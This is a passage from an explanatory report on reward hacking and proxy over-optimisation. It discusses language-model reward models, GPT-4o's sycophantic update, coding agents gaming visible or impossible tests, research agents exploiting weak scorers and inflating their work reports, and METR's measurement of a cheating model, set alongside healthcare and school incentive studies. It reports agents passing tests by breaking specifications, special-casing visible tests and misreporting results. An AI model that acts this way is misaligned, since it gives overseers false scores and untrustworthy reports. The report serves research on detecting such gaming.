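$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

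where $K$ is the limit on KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof uses the fact that $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers and provide no information about the rest. The best of a limited number of random draws is only modestly better than the average, and the advantage grows slowly as the number of draws increases. Once $K$ is larger than the logarithm, letting the model move further from its starting point can't raise the bound. A team with few comparisons should therefore stop optimising sooner than a team with many.

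The experiments give stronger support for slow growth than for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to separate them. A straight line in $M$ explained only 57.1%. With the two larger proxies and error-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ did significantly better than the alternatives. The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed about a third of the labels. However, they selected and reweighted answers that a model had already written, and did not train the language model itself. They leave tests with human preferences and real training to future work.

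### When the score rises and the task suffers

The hump-shaped curve is only one possible outcome. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, identifies over-optimisation when the proxy score rises from one step to the next while independently assessed performance on the task falls. The test applies whether developers train a model, select among its answers or repeatedly revise its written instructions. Wahi calculated what happens in an invented case with five possible answers, but ran no new experiments on language models.

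The starting model gives a worthless answer 50% of the time, the best answer (worth 0.9) 16% of the time, and a poor answer (worth 0.1) 0.5% of the time. The other two answers are middling. Proxy A gives its highest score to the rare poor answer, and proxy B to the common worthless one. The average results of best-of-n sampling, calculated from Wahi's figures, are as follows.

| Answers sampled | Proxy A score | True value under A | Proxy B score | True value under B |
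|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Under proxy A, performance follows the familiar pattern of rising and then falling as optimisation increases. The proxy is useful up to about eight answers because its worst mistake concerns an answer the model hardly ever writes. Under proxy B, performance falls as soon as there are two answers to choose from, so no amount of optimisation helps. Limiting optimisation protects against mistakes about behaviour that is rare for the model, but not against mistakes about its usual behaviour.

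Wahi also worked through a more restricted method, meant to resemble revising a prompt, which can shift the probabilities only forward or backward along one direction, and only by a limited amount. With this method, the true value ended at 0.60 under proxy A, barely past its peak, but fell to 0.04 under proxy B.

Some proxies cause no reversal. If a proxy overstates every answer by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, and choosing the highest score does no harm. But a proxy can also mislead without causing a reversal. In a working system that Wahi had described earlier, a program repeatedly revised the instructions of a model that looked for defects, and an AI judge checked whether the model's reasons agreed with the expected ones. One revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the precision with which the model identified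 defects did not change. The higher pass rate almost certainly reflected no real improvement, but a test that looks only for a decline would miss this because nothing got worse. Wahi accepts that the test isn't a complete definition of reward hacking. An evaluator also has to check whether performance on the task improved by an amount comparable to the rise in the score.

The distance a model has moved also does not reliably indicate how misleading its score is, because the direction of the change matters. Suppose a model chooses equally among three worthless answers, and the proxy wrongly gives the second a score of 1 and the others 0. Raising the first answer's share to 70% and reducing each of the others to 15% produces a KL divergence of 0.28 and lowers the undeserved average score from 0.33 to 0.15. Raising the second answer's share to 40% and reducing only the third's produces a divergence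 of only 0.013 but raises the undeserved average score to 0.40.

### What the training curves leave out

Developers commonly watch the reward and the KL divergence during training. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) argues that these two curves give no sign that quality has begun to fall, because training is designed to raise the reward and the divergence stays within the limit the developers set. In the worked example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, both curves look equally healthy just before and just after quality begins to fall at $d = 5$.

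To predict the peak from $d$, a developer needs values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which researchers can only estimate by collecting gold scores. These values also change with the reward model's size and training data, so estimates from one project may not suit another. A cautious limit on the divergence may well stop training before the peak, but the developer can't confirm this without measuring quality separately.

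Bajaj's argument relies on the 2022 experiment and adds no new measurements. The paper also describes the gold scores as human preferences, although a model produced them. The logic doesn't depend on where the scores came from, but using a model's scores means the paper offers no direct evidence about how people's opinion of the answers changes during training.

Even a separate measure of quality can miss a loss of variety if it scores each answer alone. Training can make a model give nearly the same good answer again and again, and every answer would still pass inspection. Bajaj cites a study by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 across five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Developers have to look at many answers together to notice such a change.

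### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes *sycophancy* as pursuing human approval, for instance by exploiting raters' quirks instead of giving better answers.

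The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In the post-mortem, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI says the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how that can happen without either signal changing. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users' clicks give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 8. If clicks make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.4. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.0 to 6.5. The two answers tie at 40%, so a small increase in the weight on clicks has a large effect if it crosses that point.

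Most of the evidence before the launch was favourable. OpenAI reports that its offline evaluations, which it runs before users see a model, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI also has in-house experts spend time talking to each new model, in sessions it calls "vibe checks". Willison (2025), a software developer who discussed the post-mortem on his blog, took the term as further evidence that the AI industry relies on impressions.

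Some of the expert testers were right to say that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a launch measured it. Its research on whether models mirror their users and whether users come to rely on them emotionally was not yet part of the launch process either. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, the positive A/B tests persuaded the company to go ahead.

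The A/B tests were a weaker check than they seemed because they measured whether people liked the new model over a short period, which is much the same thing that the thumbs-up button records. A model that had learned to win approval would probably do well on both, so the two measures could be wrong for the same reason and their agreement offered little reassurance.

A few testers' unease isn't enough to conclude that OpenAI should have delayed the launch. GPT-4o had already had five major updates, and OpenAI hasn't said how often testers had similar doubts about versions that turned out to be fine. OpenAI would have done better to find out what was bothering the testers, perhaps by counting how often the old and new versions agreed with users who were plainly wrong.

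OpenAI's explanation of the cause is also less certain than some summaries suggest. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer post-mortem, in a passage Willison quotes, gives an "early assessment" that each change had looked beneficial by itself but that together they may have caused the sycophancy. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes one change at a time, or scores from successive stages of training. The case therefore shows that a model can do well on approval and badly on an outcome nobody measured, but it doesn't show a peak followed by a decline like the one in the 2022 experiment.

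After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI also concluded in its post-mortem that companies should test for behavioural problems in models as they would for any other safety risk. OpenAI also said it would change how it collects and uses feedback to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and would give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves.

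Long-term satisfaction may be a better proxy than an immediate click, but training on it makes it another rewarded metric. A sycophancy test used only to help decide whether to launch a model isn't part of the reward, unless developers start choosing between versions by their scores on it. The test detects only sycophancy, so OpenAI still needs testers who can notice problems nobody has thought to measure.

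## Coding agents scored by automated tests

Checking whether a program works is easier than checking whether an answer is good. The experiments on reward models had to use a model's scores in place of people's opinions, but a developer who wants a function that sorts lists can run it on a few lists and look at the results. Developers therefore often use automated tests to judge a *coding agent*, a language model that can edit files, run programs and revise its work over many steps. But the tests cover only part of what the developer wants, and some are wrong.

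### How tests become the target

A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The simplest score is the share of tests that the program passes. Suppose a developer asks for a function that gives the number of days in any year, and supplies tests for 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2024. An agent writes a function that returns 366 for every year divisible by four and 365 for the rest. It scores 100%. But 1900 and 2100 aren't leap years, so the function would score only 50% on a second set of tests for 1900, 2000, 2028 and 2100.

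Developers use such scores to reward agents during training, choose between versions of a program, and compare agents on *benchmarks* (standard sets of tasks). An agent that can see the tests usually runs them, reads which ones failed, and changes the program until they pass. If the result is 50,000 lines long, the developer can't read it all and may accept it because the tests pass. This process rewards the right answer for 1900 only if someone has written a test for it.

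A program can also pass most of its tests and still not work. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested one agent on five problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs that programmers had fixed in real software. On average, the agent's repairs passed 80% of the hidden tests, but it solved only one of the five problems. Five problems are too few to estimate the agent's ability, but they show that the two scores can differ widely.

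Jiang and colleagues also warn about the misuse of *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If an agent makes $n$ independent attempts and $c$ of them are fully correct, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

If an agent succeeds in 4 of 10 attempts, its pass@5 is 0.976, although someone who runs it once has only a 40% chance of success. Counting tests instead of attempts misuses the formula, because a single program that passes 4 of its 10 tests also scores 0.976, even though it doesn't work.

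### Thirty programs with two sets of tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 30 programs to write, from a parser for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The researchers' own versions range from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines. Each task has a written specification, unfinished starter code and two sets of tests. The agent can run the *visible* tests, which each check a single feature, as often as it likes. It never sees the *held-out* tests, which combine features as a user would. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test might do both in one query and then filter the groups.

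The measure is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{gap} = \text{visible score} - \text{held-out score}.$$

The specification already requires the combinations, so the held-out tests shouldn't add requirements. A reference program for each task passes both sets of tests. The held-out score is an audit measure, like scores on the low-stakes tests in Chicago and Texas.

Zhao and colleagues did about 2,000 runs with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent that they combined with several models. In each run, a separate search program repeatedly prompted the agent for revisions. Nearly every combination of agent and search method scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but the held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code scored roughly 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones under all three search methods. For the other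 two agents, this gap depended on the method, and the method that gave Codex its best held-out score gave OpenCode its largest gap.

Larger programs had larger gaps. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Zhao and colleagues also fitted a line to the 90th percentile, the gap that only a tenth of runs exceed, and report that it rises by 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. (In the abstract they give 28 points and don't mention that the figure describes the worst runs.) They call this relationship predictable, but its $R^2$ is 0.21, so size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The large tasks also differ in other ways. For instance, seven of the nine smallest tasks use Python, and none of the largest do.

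The gap persisted as the agents searched for longer, and the worst cases often got worse. Earlier experiments by the same team, on speeding up code for graphics processors, had a similar result. After 10 steps, 26.4% of tasks had code that ran faster in an isolated test but didn't speed up the full job. After 100 steps, the share was 57.8%. Some of these cases may have an innocent explanation, since speeding up a small part of a job may not noticeably speed up the whole.

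### Reward hacking or ordinary failure

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap", but when they inspected the programs they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had written features that worked separately but failed together. One database scored 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the held-out ones for this reason. Zhao and colleagues describe this pattern as a natural result of working on one feature at a time.

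Weaker models also had larger gaps than stronger ones, probably because they couldn't build the harder parts of the program. If clever exploits caused most of the gap, stronger models should have had the larger gaps, because they should be better at finding exploits. The weaker models could still get nearly full marks on the visible tests, so a developer who compared models by those tests would barely notice the difference.

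The gap doesn't prove that the visible tests changed what the agents did, because the held-out tests are harder. A programmer who had never seen the visible tests might also score lower on the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) that Claude had written under human supervision. Its developers had checked it against a different set of more than 900 programs. It scored 97.8% on SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nobody had used SpecBench's tests to develop this compiler, so gaming them can't explain the gap. Almost all of the gap arose because the compiler accepted faulty programs it should have rejected, which its developers' tests had never checked for.

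Agents that wrote a compiler without supervision had a median gap of 55 points. The supervised compiler also had human help and far more tests, so 40 of those points may not all have come from chasing the visible tests. To measure the effect of the visible tests, researchers would have to give the same agents the same tasks with and without them.

Some of the unsupervised compilers had a gap of zero because they didn't work at all and failed both sets of tests. Ranking agents by the gap alone would put a useless program above a mostly working one, so evaluators also have to report the held-out score.

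One compiler run is a clear case of reward hacking. Codex wrote a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out tests. Later in the same run, it produced a program that scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out tests, because the program could not compile anything outside the visible tests. The search program kept the later program because it compared the two by their visible scores.

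Zhao and colleagues then made the visible tests more like the held-out ones by adding tests that combined features. The gap for one database task fell from 35 points to 9, though that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth 9 points. The gap grew by 25 points for the C compiler and hardly changed for several other tasks. Better tests seem to help when the agent can do the work but has had no signal that it matters.

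### Tests that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses a different design that makes it easier to separate cheating from inability. It changes the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradict the written specification. In the *one-off* version, a single test expects a wrong answer, for example that 7 is not a prime number. In the *conflicting* version, two tests expect different answers to the same question. In the main experiments, the researchers told agents to follow the specification over the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. An agent that follows these instructions scores 0%, so every pass is a violation.

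GPT-5, the best-performing model in these experiments, passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of short programming puzzles. The SWE-bench tasks involve several files of real software, which may offer more opportunities to cheat.

More capable models generally cheated more often on ImpossibleBench, whereas on SpecBench they had smaller gaps. These findings are compatible because the only way to score on ImpossibleBench is to break the rules, and a stronger model is more likely to succeed at that. On SpecBench, a stronger model can do better by writing a better program. The cheating rate also counts only successful attempts, so a weak model that tries to cheat and fails is not counted as cheating. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 were exceptions to the trend, as they cheated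 less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often models cheated on the puzzles. In the conflicting version, GPT-5 cheated on as many as 92% of puzzles under looser wording and 1% under the strictest. The loosest instructions asked agents to follow the specification and also pass every test, which was impossible, so a model may have broken the specification partly because it had been told to pass the tests. This explanation is weaker for the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where strict wording reduced GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%.

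Zhong and colleagues also changed the conditions under which the agents worked. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing, but agents solved fewer ordinary tasks. When agents could read the tests but not change them, their ordinary performance recovered, but some cheating remained. Letting agents stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

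In another comparison, agents could submit several times and learn which tests had failed. On average across the models, this raised the share of ordinary SWE-bench tasks solved from 80% to 83% and the share of impossible tasks passed from 33% to 38%. A developer who tracked only the first figure would adopt repeated submissions as an improvement, without knowing that they also made cheating more common.

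### Agents that run their own experiments

A research agent can influence its score in more ways than an agent that only writes code, because it may also choose the data, run the evaluation and write up the result. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models 38 research tasks. Each task had a scorer that the agent could consult while it worked and a separate evaluator that recalculated the result on data the agent couldn't access. The instructions neither asked for reward hacking nor forbade it.

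Agents hacked 30.5% of the open-ended research tasks, but only 2.9% of tasks that asked for a specific piece of working code. All 17 models hacked at least three tasks, and the type of task explained far more of the variation than the model did. Huang and colleagues deliberately used scorers that only loosely measured the goal, so their figures measure how often agents exploit a weak scorer. The rate in ordinary research could be much lower.

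Huang and colleagues also examined when 57 of these hacks began. They could identify the starting point in 51, and the median was 71% of the way through the run. The agent had often explored the task and its scoring for some time before that, so a record of the whole run can reveal more than the finished program.

Huang and colleagues tested a held-out check by giving agents permission to game the scorer on 16 tasks with pass marks above the best results obtained honestly. They confirmed reward hacking in 505 of 677 attempts. When they reran the submissions on held-out data, the check missed 38 of the 505 hacks, or 7.5%. The check is good, but passing it doesn't prove that the work was honest. The true share of misses could be higher, because a panel of language models confirmed the hacks, and any that it overlooked aren't among the 505.

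Agents also describe their work to users, and tests of the program don't check that description. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) documents cases where the tests passed but the agent hadn't achieved the outcome it reported. It recommends scoring the accuracy of the report separately from success at the task. Two agents that left the same fault in a program would then get equal credit for the work, but the one that mentioned the fault would score higher for its report.

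### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

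METR summarises a model's ability as its *50% time horizon*, the length of task at which it would be expected to succeed half the time. Length here means how long a human expert needs, so a horizon of 11 hours doesn't mean that the model works for 11 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks, runs the model six times on each and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

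$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k},$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of success at a task that takes a person $t$ hours, $h$ is the time horizon and $k$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half. With a horizon of 2 hours and $k = 1$, the model would succeed at 20% of 8-hour tasks.

The estimate depends on how METR treats runs in which the model cheated. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 30-hour tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator drops the five cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure suggests a horizon above 30 hours. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol follow.

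| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Its usual method gives no credit for cheating, but a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Dropping the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. All three estimates also depend on how much of the cheating METR noticed, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how much models cheat.

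The second and third estimates are also well above 16 hours, the length beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. At six runs each, they account for about 30 runs, so a different ruling on a few of them could change the estimate substantially.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgment fits the lowest of the three estimates, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

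The evaluation wasn't fully independent, because OpenAI supplied some of the evidence and had to approve the post before publication. METR reports that this review didn't change its conclusions, but advises the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to hide it. A falling rate of detected cheating is therefore hard to interpret without a way to check how much cheating goes undetected.

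### A security check that changed no rankings

Adding another outcome doesn't always change the result. Jiang and colleagues suspected that ranking agents by tests alone might favour those that write working but insecure code. They had three agents attempt ten programming problems eight times each. They first counted the attempts that passed every test, and then only those that also passed a security scan. Each agent's score was the same under both counts (1.000, 0.988 and 0.793), so the ranking didn't change.

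The perfect agreement between the two rankings is weak evidence that the security check was unnecessary. Three agents can be ranked in only six orders, so two unrelated rankings would be identical or exactly reversed one time in three, which gives the reported $p$-value of 0.333. That is the lowest possible value with three agents, so no result could have been statistically significant.

The scan was also lenient. It checked for seven insecure patterns, deducted one-seventh of the score for each one it found, and required a score of at least 0.80, so a program with one insecure pattern would score 0.86 and pass. Half of the problems were standard algorithms that gave agents no reason to write insecure code.

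Jiang and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call for a larger test. They also report that the agents with scores of 0.988 and 0.793 were the same model with different names in their instructions, so the name apparently affected the ranking more than security did.

### Tests that reject correct programs

A failed test can also be the test's fault. OpenAI helped to create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers screen 1,699 problems and keep 500. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company re-examined 138 of the 500 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

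| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the problem doesn't specify, such as a particular function name | 35.5% |
| Tests check for extra features that the problem doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed, and an agent could write a correct repair for many of them and still fail. If none of them were solvable, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Progress on the benchmark had slowed, which could have looked like a limit on the models' ability even though the tests caused much of the slowdown.

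But the same audit also found a reason scores could be too high. The problems come from public software projects, and every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some of them. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently by using such knowledge. Because the faulty tests lower scores and this prior exposure raises them, nobody can tell whether a score of 80.9% overstates or understates a model's ability.

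OpenAI had some interest in finding fault with tests that its own models were failing. The audit also covered only tasks that models often failed, so it was more likely to find tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient. A later audit of a replacement benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, found both kinds. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the human reviewers' main complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. OpenAI withdrew its February recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

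Held-out tests can have the same faults as visible ones. Each SpecBench task comes with a reference program that passes every test, just as each SWE-bench problem comes with a working repair, but a reference program only shows that one solution can pass. Other correct solutions may still fail, so some of SpecBench's gap could come from held-out tests rejecting correct work. To find out how much, engineers would have to review the failures by hand, as OpenAI's reviewers did.

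## Which other outcomes to track, and whether to reward them

OpenAI's reviewers found the faulty coding tests by reading 138 problems closely. Few evaluators can check everything a policy might affect in such detail, so most have to choose a few outcomes in advance. In the hospital, school and AI cases, five kinds of channel changed or strengthened the first verdict.

### Five kinds of channel

An audit measure detects gains that exist only in the rewarded metric, as the national test did in Texas. But it can't detect an error it shares with the rewarded metric. OpenAI's A/B tests, for example, favoured the flattering version of GPT-4o. A second mathematics test also can't detect that pupils have come to dislike school.

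To detect selection, an evaluator has to follow the cases the metric no longer counts. This means tracking a group whose membership the policy can't change, such as everyone who has a heart attack. But a wide group dilutes the effect. Only 16% of elderly heart-attack patients had a bypass within a year, so a policy that raised the death rate among bypass patients by 2 percentage points would raise the rate in the whole group by about 0.3 points, which is easy to miss.

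Tracking outcomes that compete for the same effort, such as the defect rate in the Fujian factories, shows what people gave up to earn the reward. These outcomes can also count in a policy's favour, as science scores did in India. But an evaluator can track only the outcomes that someone thought of. It helps to imagine before the launch how people could game the metric, which Manheim calls "pre-gaming".

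Records of how a result was produced, such as the number of diagnoses on a claim or the log of an agent's actions, help explain why the metric moved. They are weaker evidence about whether the policy served its goal. For example, admissions records from English emergency departments showed real distortion under the four-hour limit, yet the limit appears to have saved lives. The people under the incentive also often keep these records themselves and so can alter them.

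Tracking later outcomes can reveal gains that fade and benefits that take time to appear. Kenyan pupils' gains on the rewarded exams disappeared once the prizes ended, while New York's tenure rule probably did harm before it did good. But later results often arrive after a decision is due, and by then many other things may have affected them.

| Kind of channel | Case and channel | Verdict from the rewarded metric | Verdict with the channel |
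|---|---|---|---|
| Audit measure | Kenyan teachers' prizes: a separate exam | Pupils learned more | The prizes mostly paid for exam practice |
| Cases that left the count | Surgeons' report cards: all heart-attack patients | Fewer patients died | No clear fall in deaths, and more heart failure among sicker patients |
| Outcomes that compete for effort | Teachers' pay in Pakistan: pupils' wish to change school | Two pay schemes did equally well | Pay based on managers' ratings looks better |
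| Records of how the result was produced | Readmission penalty: diagnoses on each claim | A large improvement | A new billing form produced about half of it |
| Later outcomes | Four-hour limit: deaths in the following month and year | Patients left sooner | The limit probably saved lives |

### Pairing each rewarded measure with an unrewarded one

A study of Medicare's Pathways to Success programme shows how to build such channels into an evaluation from the start. The programme covers *accountable care organizations*, groups of doctors and hospitals that take joint responsibility for a set of patients. Medicare lets a group keep part of the savings if it spends less than a benchmark and meets quality goals. In 2018, 82% of the groups faced no penalty for overspending. Pathways, which began in July 2019, required them to start sharing losses too, some within a year.

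In *Association of Pathways to Success Launch With Quality in Beneficiaries With Traditional Medicare*, Ying, Shay and colleagues (2025) paired each of two measures that count towards the groups' quality goals with one that doesn't. A group could reduce hospital admissions for heart failure by treating patients in the emergency department and sending them home, so the researchers also counted those emergency visits. A group could reduce readmissions by placing returning patients under observation, so they also counted observation stays. They expected the rewarded measures to fall and the unrewarded ones to rise.

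The study used a 20% sample of Medicare records to compare the groups' patients with patients whose doctors belonged to no group. It compared the first nine months of 2018 with the nine months starting in July 2019, leaving out the time between, when groups might already have been reacting to the announcement.

| Measure | Rewarded? | Change in the groups | Change relative to other patients (95% confidence interval) |
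|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-failure admissions per 1,000 heart-failure patients per quarter | Yes | −15.9 | +3.5 (−4.8 to +11.9) |
| Emergency visits for heart failure without admission, per 1,000 | No | −13.4 | +6.5 (−3.7 to +16.6) |
| Readmissions within 30 days | Yes | +0.32 points | +0.61 points (+0.23 to +0.98) |
| Observation stays within 30 days of discharge | No | +0.30 points | −0.16 points (−0.33 to +0.02) |

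Heart-failure admissions fell by 16% in the groups, but they fell slightly more among other patients. Readmissions rose relative to those among other patients, by 0.58 to 1.19 points in the researchers' alternative analyses.

Observation stays, which weren't rewarded, help to explain that increase. If hospitals had begun admitting patients whom they used to place under observation, observation stays should have fallen by about as much as readmissions rose. The estimated fall is only about a quarter of the rise and isn't statistically significant, so more patients probably did return to hospital. The researchers suggest that the incentive didn't reach the people treating them, because earlier work had found that most doctors in these organisations didn't know about the group's goals and still earned a fee for each service.

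The study found no clear benefit and no sign of the two evasions it was designed to detect, but the evidence is limited. The interval for heart-failure admissions includes both a 5% fall and a 12% rise, and the study covers two of the programme's 33 rewarded measures over nine months. After Pathways began, 153 groups left and 395 stayed. Groups with high quality and low costs were more likely to leave, so an incentive can change which organisations are counted as well as which patients.

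### When the extra channels carry rewards too

An authority that finds a useful channel may be tempted to pay for that as well. In a 2016 paper on paying doctors for quality, quoted by the health policy blog Healthcare Economist, T. B. Sherry concluded that a reward is guaranteed to increase a service only when no other service is rewarded. When two or more services are rewarded, the effect on each is ambiguous.

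The clinic model shows why. Suppose the authority pays $b_q$ for each unit of promptness and $b_s$ for each unit of careful examination, and ignore padding. Compared with no bonus, the two kinds of work change by

$$\Delta q = \frac{b_q - c\,b_s}{1-c^2}, \qquad \Delta s = \frac{b_s - c\,b_q}{1-c^2}.$$

Careful examination therefore falls whenever $b_s$ is less than $c\,b_q$, even though the authority is paying for it. These are the results for the first clinic, where $c = 0.5$ and staff did 2 units of each task without a bonus.

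| Bonus for promptness | Bonus for careful examination | Promptness | Careful examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.67 | 1.87 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The small bonus in the second row does some good, but careful examination still ends up below where it started. Equal bonuses don't always solve the problem either. In Healthcare Economist's example, doctors earn the same for two preventive services, but one takes less time, so they may do more of that one and less of the other.

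Sherry advised rewarding fewer measures, watching the unrewarded services, and preferring to reward services that doctors tend to deliver together with other useful care. In the clinic model, such services have a negative $c$.

### An agent with five rewards

Language models can run into a similar problem. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a model with 4 billion parameters to answer questions by searching for information. Rewarding only correct answers had disappointing results. It also couldn't distinguish an agent that searched and used what it found from one that answered from memory and happened to be right as often. Verma therefore replaced the single reward with a weighted sum:

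$$R = F + w_gG - w_cC - w_rD - w_aA.$$

$F$ measures, from 0 to 1, how well the answer matches the correct one, and $G$ measures how much of the answer's wording appears in the passages the agent retrieved. The other terms penalize the number of searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands.

At step 500, the agent matched the correct answer exactly on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and the grounding score to about 88%, but the exact-match rate had fallen to about 19.9%. Training broke down at step 1,302, when the answers exceeded the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training broke down again by step 1,416.

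A sum permits this because it rewards good behaviour whether or not the answer is right. Suppose one answer scores 0.6 for correctness and 0.2 for the behavioural terms combined, and another scores 0.3 and 0.7. The second answer is half as correct, but its total is 1.0 against 0.8, so training favours it. The agent made about one query per question at step 1,000, which doesn't fit Verma's description of it as searching a lot to look diligent. It may instead have learned to search once and reuse the wording of the results, which would score well for grounding and incur few penalties.

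Verma's remedy was to multiply the behavioural terms by a *gate* that stays closed when the answer is wrong:

$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,B, \qquad \sigma(F) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-F}},$$

where $B$ is the sum of the behavioural terms. The first answer now scores 0.68 and the second 0.42. Verma reports that the gate stopped the agent from gaining reward by getting worse at the task. It has costs, though. If nearly every answer is wrong, the gate stays shut and the agent learns nothing about how to search. The penalties disappear for wrong answers too, so twenty useless searches before a completely wrong answer cost the agent nothing.

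Verma also argues that changing the weights would only have moved the problem elsewhere, which is overstated. If the behavioural terms together could change the total reward by at most 0.1, the agent could never gain by giving up more than 0.1 of correctness, though it would probably learn less about searching from such small terms.

The account doesn't show that extra rewards are harmful in general. A run that rewarded only correctness also collapsed, and its agent made far too many searches. Verma says the experiments that removed one behavioural term at a time are unfinished, so nobody knows which terms were useful.

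### Constraints in place of weights

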